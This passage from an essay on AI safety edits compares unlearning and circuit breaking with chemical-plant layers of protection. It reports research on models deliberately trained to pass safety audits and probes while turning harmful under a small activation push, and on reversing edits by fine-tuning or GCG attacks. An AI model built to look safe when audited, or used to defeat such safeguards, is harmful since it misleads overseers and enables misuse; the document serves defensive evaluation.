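Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that a shift may occur because the knowledge was removed, suppressed or rerouted, and that TRIAGE cannot distinguish between these. They recommend TRIAGE for finding edited models that need further testing, but it does not measure how much of the hazard remains.

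### Models built to pass an audit

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model could pass ordinary safety tests and still be very easy to turn harmful. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the safety that such tests certify and the vulnerability that appears when someone interferes with the model.

They trained three small open-weight models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B) to keep refusing harmful requests in normal use, but to comply when a fixed vector was added to their activations at one middle layer. The vector was 6% as large as the model's typical activations there, and pointed from the original model's activations towards those of a version trained to be harmful. They also trained each model so that its activations on harmful requests resembled the harmful version's, even while it refused.

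Under observation, the altered models looked as safe as the originals. They complied with 0% to 5% of direct harmful requests, compared with 0% to 13% for the originals. A probe of the models' internal activity during their answers also could not distinguish the altered models from the originals.

Jiang and colleagues then searched for pushes that would make the models give harmful answers, using the same size limit as in training. These pushes got harmful answers from the altered models on 54% to 86% of requests, compared with 3% to 48% for the originals. Random pushes of the same size worked at most 12% of the time. When they fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, the altered models reached 80% compliance by the fifth step, the first point they checked. The originals took 10 to 25 steps to reach that level.

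However, the ordinary tests in this experiment were rather mild, with only 15 jailbreak prompts built from six simple templates. When Jiang and colleagues ran the automated attack GCG, it succeeded on 52% of requests to the altered Llama model and 16% of requests to the original. A more demanding behavioural test would therefore have exposed at least one of the three models.

Jiang and colleagues built these models on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. But one such model is enough to prove that a model can pass this kind of audit while the hazard remains. Gu, Huang and colleagues report in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* that models with ordinary safety training can also give unsafe answers after minor changes to their internal activity.

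Jiang and colleagues also tested five published models, including the circuit-breaking version of Llama-3-8B. That model gave no harmful answers to 60 requests, whether the researchers pushed its activity in an optimised direction or along the direction associated with refusal. The test was too easy to show much about circuit breaking, because even the ordinary Llama-3-8B complied with only 2% of requests under the first push and 8% under the second, at the 6% strength. The researchers also did not report fine-tuning any of the published models, so the result has little bearing on whether the circuit breakers would survive retraining.

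To compare models, they divided the damage a push does by a measure of its size:

Latent Vulnerability Score = fall in harmlessness / log(1 + size of push)

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a push of size 1.72 lowers a model's harmlessness rating by 1 point. The natural logarithm of 1 + 1.72 is about 1, so the score is about 1. If it takes a push of size 6.39 to lower another model's rating by 1 point, the logarithm is about 2 and the score is about 0.5. At the targeted layer, the altered models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals.

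However, an openly harmful model scores close to zero because it has no safety left to lose. A model that never had the dangerous ability would presumably also score close to zero. The score is useful for finding a fragile safeguard, but it can't distinguish a model with no hazard from one with no safeguard.

### A recovery ratio

The most direct way to measure what an edit has removed is to turn the never-trained standard into a number:

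Recovery ratio = cost of restoring the capability in the edited model / cost of teaching it to a never-trained model

The attacker's work can be measured in training steps, tokens or money, as long as both halves of the ratio use the same unit. If, hypothetically, the edited model needs 100 steps and the never-trained model needs 10,000, the ratio is 0.01, meaning the attacker does only 1% of the work the never-trained model would require. A ratio near 1 meets the never-trained standard.

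Unlike Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, which compares accuracies, the recovery ratio compares costs and is worse when it is low.

Some published experiments already include the figures needed to calculate a real ratio. For RMU, Shilov and colleagues' token counts for biology give 13 million/92 million, or about 0.14. Rathi and Radford's factor of 13 for medicine gives 1/13, or about 0.08. Both experiments used small models, but they suggest that RMU leaves most of the capability in place.

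A ratio can also exceed 1. It was about 20 in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model with active suppression. The part above 1 comes from the added barrier, not from more complete removal.

The recovery ratio depends on the attacker's data and method. In fine-tuning tests by Jiang and colleagues, the original Gemma model took 10 steps to reach 80% compliance when trained on one set of harmful examples and 20 when trained on another. The original Llama model took 17 steps on the first set and about 12 on the second. The altered Gemma model needed half as many steps as the original on the first set and two thirds as many on the second. These comparisons don't include a never-trained model, so they don't give recovery ratios, but a recovery ratio would vary in the same way.

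The measured effort needed to restore a capability is also only an upper estimate, because somebody may find an easier method. If a better attack cut the invented 100 steps to 10, the ratio would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, although the edited model would be the same. The effort needed to teach the never-trained model is an upper estimate too, and an easier way of teaching it would raise the ratio. Researchers should therefore publish both measurements and search equally hard for easier ways to restore the capability and to teach it to the never-trained model.

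Damage to the model can also raise the ratio, because retraining has to repair the model before it can restore the knowledge. The ratio is therefore meaningful only with evidence that the edited model still works. Measuring it also requires a test to determine when the capability has returned, and if that test is WMDP, the ratio has the same weaknesses as multiple-choice questions.

The biggest practical obstacle is obtaining a comparison model. It should match the edited model in size and training, except that its training data never included the hazardous material. Ataee and Triantafillou describe full retraining as generally infeasible for modern language models. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* can serve as the comparison for edits to their unfiltered counterpart, but not for edits to a much larger model. Researchers could measure the ratio in small models and extrapolate, but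 this is risky because a ratio can change a great deal with size. Glarou and Jaggi's factor of 20 was only 3 in their smallest model.

Even a ratio of 1 may offer little protection, because a never-trained model can be cheap to teach, as Maiwald and colleagues' protein models were. Developers should therefore report both the ratio and the cost in money.

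## What an edit is worth as one layer among several

An edit can stop most people who ask for a capability even if the capability remains in the model. Chemical engineers have a standard method for valuing safeguards that work most of the time, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Several companies developed their own versions in the 1990s, and *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), gave the industry a common one. Before LOPA, according to CCPS, the loudest or most persistent person occasionally decided how many safeguards a process needed.

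### How a layer earns credit

Engineers using LOPA take one accident scenario at a time. They estimate how often the initiating event, the failure that starts the accident, happens in a year. They then multiply by the probability that each protective layer fails when the plant needs it:

Accidents per year = initiating events per year × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × …

Here *P*₁ is the first layer's probability of failure, *P*₂ the second's, and so on. In an example from *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, a course by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, a control loop fails once every ten years. The operator who should respond to the alarm and a set of check valves each fail 1 time in 10. The accident should therefore happen 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year, or once every 1,000 years. If the company tolerates such an accident only once every 10,000 years, it needs another layer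 that fails no more than 1 time in 10.

According to the Kenexis course, a safeguard enters the calculation only if it is designed for the particular hazard, works independently of the initiating event and the other layers, cuts the risk at least tenfold, and can be audited. A company can't count staff training or routine maintenance as a layer, or count the same operator twice.

Companies often break these rules, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). Bridges and Dowell were two of the 2001 book's main authors. All three complain that companies copy failure probabilities from published lists without checking that their own equipment achieves them. A layer gets no credit unless the company maintains it well enough to achieve the stated probability, and a plant's own test records take precedence over published figures.

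Their best example is the relief valve, which opens to let out excess pressure. In several companies' studies, relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But many relief valves have a manual valve in the same line, and the relief valve can't work if the manual one is shut. Workers had left it shut about 1% to 4% of the time, even when it was tagged as sealed open. A committee writing guidance for CCPS therefore decided that a relief valve with such a manual valve should count as failing 1 time in 10, until the plant proves that its workers make this mistake less than 0.5% of the time or installs something more reliable.

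The same rule would change how developers value an edit. An attack success rate measures how often attacks get past an intact edit. The full failure probability should also include the chance that a later update has weakened the edit, that a customer has fine-tuned it away, or that someone has deployed an unedited version of the model by mistake. Suppose an intact edit fails 3% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that an update has undone it, in which case it always fails. The overall failure probability is then 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 1, or about 13%, more than four times the rate for the intact edit.

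### Deleting a scenario or discounting it

CCPS lists process design, "including inherently safer concepts", among the protective layers of a typical plant. According to *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, an article on a forum for automation engineers, some companies assume that an inherently safer design makes certain scenarios impossible, so they delete those scenarios from the analysis. Others give the design a failure probability above zero and count it as a layer. The article accepts both practices.

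A trade forum is not much of an authority, but the second practice fits CCPS's own list. AIChE also says a guide for LOPA practitioners covers how to keep "inherently safer, passive" concepts effective, which suggests that they can fail.

Each practice makes sense for a different kind of design. An engineer can safely leave solvent fires out of the analysis of a plant that has no solvent, but should assign a failure probability to a reactor strong enough to hold a runaway reaction, because steel corrodes.

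If the developer of an edited model deletes the scenario, the calculation stops there, so the filters seem to contribute nothing and nobody has a reason to test the edit again. If the developer instead assumes that the edit fails 1 time in 10, the filters still matter and somebody has to check that figure. Deleting the scenario would require evidence that it can't happen, which researchers don't have for circuit breaking or RMU.

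Training-data filtering has a better claim to inherent safety than editing does, but only for some scenarios. If testing were good enough, a developer might no longer need to analyse the scenario in which a user asks the model for dangerous facts and it supplies them from memory. The developer would still have to analyse what happens when a user pastes those facts into the prompt or fine-tunes the model on them. Judging each scenario separately is more accurate than calling a whole model inherently safe.

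### A thousand attempts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people try to misuse a closed model 1,000 times a year. A filter on incoming requests fails 1 time in 100, and an edit to the model fails 1 time in 10. If the two fail independently, 1 attempt a year succeeds (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1).

The filter misses ten attempts, and the calculation assumes that the edit stops nine of them. But those ten are unlikely to be typical. They probably got past the filter because someone had disguised them, and the same disguise may defeat the edit. In the worst case all ten succeed, and the edit adds no protection beyond the filter's, even though it would stop 900 of the 1,000 attempts if the developer tested it alone.

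The general formula is:

Successful attempts = attempts × *P*(filter fails) × *P*(edit fails, given that the filter has failed)

To estimate the last term, a developer has to collect harmful requests that get past the filter and try them on the edited model. An attack success rate measured on the model alone isn't enough.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, so 100 attempts succeed. If someone also reverses the edit and shares the resulting model, all 1,000 attempts may succeed.

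| Situation | Calculation | Successful attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, independent failures | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 |
| Closed model, same inputs defeat both | 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 | 10 |
| Open weights, edit intact | 1,000 × 0.1 | 100 |
| Open weights, edit reversed | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |

In the closed model, the edit stops at most ten attempts, because the filter has already caught the other 990. In the open model, it stops 900 unless someone removes it, which is easier to do there than in the closed model.

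The table also assumes each attempt is a separate event, but attackers can try again. If each wording had an independent 1-in-10 chance of defeating the edit, someone who tried ten wordings would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The company that runs a closed model can notice repeated attempts and block the account, but nobody can do this for a downloaded copy.

### Shared failures

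Bridges and colleagues describe companies that make a safety system look better by splitting it in two on paper. The system might have two sensors and two shut-off valves connected to one controller. Counting it as two systems, each with its own sensor and valve, makes failure seem much less likely, but the calculation leaves out the controller that both halves depend on. Bridges and colleagues say engineers cannot use LOPA at all if layers are not independent. They need a fault tree or an event tree, which are more detailed methods that can account for shared causes.

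A developer could easily make the same mistake with a language model. Zou and colleagues trained their probes on the same data as their circuit breakers, so a kind of harm missing from that data might get past both. Multiplying their failure probabilities would treat the two as independent and could understate the chance that both fail.

An input filter and an edit are probably more independent than that. The filter reads the request, while circuit breaking responds to the model's internal activity as the answer forms. A cipher might hide a request from a small filter and still lead the model into a state that triggers the circuit breaker. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) recommends combining filters of different kinds, and an edit differs from an input filter more than a second input filter would. But both are trained to recognise harm from examples, often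 chosen by the same company. The hyphenated drug name that delayed Zou and colleagues' circuit breaker could also get past a filter that looks for particular words.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report on practices among leading AI developers, describes testing safeguards separately and together. Separate tests make it easier to find the weak component, while combined tests can reveal failures that appear only when components interact, including the overlap that determines whether one or ten attempts succeed in the example.

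Layers have a good record in the chemical industry. The Process Improvement Institute, the consultancy where Bridges and Dowell work, reports that it has never seen an accident in which two layers had been properly designed and maintained. It bases this on millions of scenario-years, a count that adds together the years in which each possible accident could have happened. This is encouraging but somewhat circular, because investigators may take an accident as proof that a layer was badly designed or maintained. The record also mostly covers accidents rather than deliberate attacks. A stuck relief valve does not cause the pressure in a tank to rise, but an attacker who finds a gap in a model's defences will keep using it.

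For this reason, Gutfraind and Bier consider it impractical to calculate the risk from language models with the usual probabilities, especially when attackers adapt. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong or say how likely each event is. Even for a chemical plant, the results are rough. Bridges warns in a poster, *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026), that the factors could usually be ten times higher or lower, and that the result can be no more certain than the least certain factor. If the edit's failure probability were anywhere from 0.01 to 1, the example's one successful attempt a year could be anything from one every ten years to ten a year.

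The calculation is still useful for comparing options, which is how an AIChE presentation, *Implementing LOPA in a Global Organization* (2020), recommends using LOPA. It shows how much a developer loses by publishing the weights or by wrongly assuming that two safeguards are independent, but it can't predict how many attacks will succeed, because the numbers are invented.

### How AI risk documents classify edits

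AI developers and researchers talk about layers of protection, but they classify edits in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum groups data filtering, unlearning and distillation as "capability limitation" because all three are meant to prevent a model from having harmful knowledge or abilities. It puts refusal training in a separate group of methods that shape how the model responds.

This scheme classifies a method by what its developers want it to do. Circuit breaking would count as capability limitation if it removed the ability to produce harmful output, and as response-shaping if it only blocked that ability. The Forum lists unlearning as exploratory and warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may reverse it. It also advises against relying on data filtering alone, since a model might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents.

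Ziosi and colleagues sort measures by where they act, from the training data to the model, the surrounding system and the wider world. They took the idea of a ranking from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. The guide puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Design comes first because a product's own characteristics are likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions.

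On this basis, Ziosi and colleagues liken data-level measures to inherently safe design and put unlearning one level down, with durability as its main open problem. They also doubt that the level at which a measure acts determines how well it works, because filtering training data seems to prevent a model from learning complex science but not from being toxic. Circuit breaking is hard to classify even within one level, since Ziosi and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues' 2024 work both as an example of unlearning and as a way of making models more robust to attack.

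In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) use three layers of controls: on the data, on the model's learning and on the finished system. The middle layer covers both refusal training and unlearning. They write that control at this level "internalizes safety, but is reversible", which is a fair description of circuit breaking. Because a safeguard inside the model can be reversed, its location is a poor guide to how permanent it is. They recommend using all three layers, since each has weaknesses that the others can partly cover.

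Safety engineers start from the hazard instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* considers a model that could help someone make weapons. The developer first asks whether it can eliminate the hazard. According to the paper, nobody can completely design the capability out, because the training data is too large. This may be slightly too pessimistic, given how well filtering worked in O'Brien and colleagues' small models. In the paper's example, the developer then adds human-feedback training, and then further safety training to reduce the remaining risk. Finally, a named person or organisation has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains.

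### Which label leads to better decisions?

The best reason to call a measure "inherent" is that the label draws attention to causes. A developer who only adds layers may never ask whether a model needs to know virology. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers rely more on safeguards added after deployment, because they can implement and assess these more reliably. Ranking inherent safety first gives them some reason to work on the harder problem of addressing causes.

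This argument supports reserving the label "inherent safety" for methods that remove the hazard. Zou and colleagues' retraining took 20 minutes on one GPU. If developers can earn the label with so little effort, they have less reason to filter their training data, which is the kind of work the label should encourage.

Calling an edit a layer also has drawbacks. The company has to keep testing it, and extra filters block more harmless requests. CCPS mentions a chemical company where people kept adding items to the list of safety-critical equipment on a "better safe than sorry" basis. The company then used LOPA to shorten the list considerably. Bridges and colleagues think the chemical industry tends to overestimate risk and spend money on safety systems it doesn't need. If tests showed that the same inputs always defeated both the filter and the edit, the AI company could reasonably drop the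 edit from its closed model, unless it also wanted protection against theft.

However, overestimating an edit is more serious than underestimating it. If the company treats an edit as a layer when the hazard is actually gone, it wastes money and annoys some users. But if it assumes the hazard is gone when the edit is only a layer, it may switch off the filter, which in the example raises the number of successful attempts from 1 to 100. It is therefore safer to call the edit a layer until someone has measured how much of the capability remains.

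Siddiqui and colleagues answer the related objection that edits are futile because nobody can remove dangerous knowledge cleanly. They argue that making a capability harder to reach is worthwhile even if a determined attacker who has the model's weights can still reach it, since most attackers have limited resources. This is a good argument for using edits, whether or not they count as inherent safety.

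### Closed weights

A company that keeps control of its model's weights can treat an edit much as a well-run plant treats a relief valve, testing it after every update, replacing it when it fails and keeping records. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls for this kind of evidence from a system's development until its retirement. The paper objects to safety cases that rest mainly on a developer having found no problems before release. It points out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests.

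The company can also learn from near misses. Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever an incident reaches the last one or two layers or someone finds a layer in a failed state. They estimate that a plant should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident that causes a loss, but the industry reports only about two. For a language model, a near miss would be a harmful request that gets past the filter before the edit stops it. In the example, there would be about nine a year if the layers were independent. Each one shows how the edit performs on the requests that matter most, although nine are too few for a precise estimate.

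Theft could matter more than ordinary misuse. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the weights, reverses the edit and publishes the result, and that all 1,000 attempts then succeed instead of 1. The expected number of successes is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 a year, and theft accounts for ten of them. If nobody could reverse the edit, only 100 attempts would succeed after a theft, and the expected number would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 2 a year. A durable edit is therefore valuable even to a company that doesn't plan to release its weights.

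### Open weights

An edit earns no credit as a layer on a model that anyone can download, because a layer has to be maintained to earn credit and the developer can't maintain the edit after release. Before publishing the weights, the developer should therefore reverse the edit, measure what the model can do, and decide whether releasing a model with those capabilities would be acceptable.

The edit would still stop many attempts if many people used the model as they found it, but the developer can't control how many do. If 900 of the 1,000 attempts used the edited model and 100 used a restored copy, 900 × 0.1 + 100 = 190 would succeed, far fewer than 1,000. If restored copies came to account for half the attempts, 500 × 0.1 + 500 = 550 would succeed, and no update could bring that number down again.

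If the model would be too dangerous without the edit, the developer can keep the weights private or train a different model on filtered data. Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence for open weights. They also think filters around the finished system are the best protection when a model assembles harmful knowledge from harmless facts, but a developer who releases the weights gives up those filters. Adding circuit breakers to a model trained on filtered data helps when a user supplies hazardous text, but only until someone fine-tunes them away.

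An edit is still worth including in an open model, because it has few downsides and stops people who don't try to get around it. How much the edit should count in the decision to publish the model depends on the harm. If the danger is a stream of abusive messages, cutting 1,000 successes to 190 is an improvement, even if it doesn't last. If a single success could start an epidemic, both numbers are far too high, and the edit should not affect the decision.
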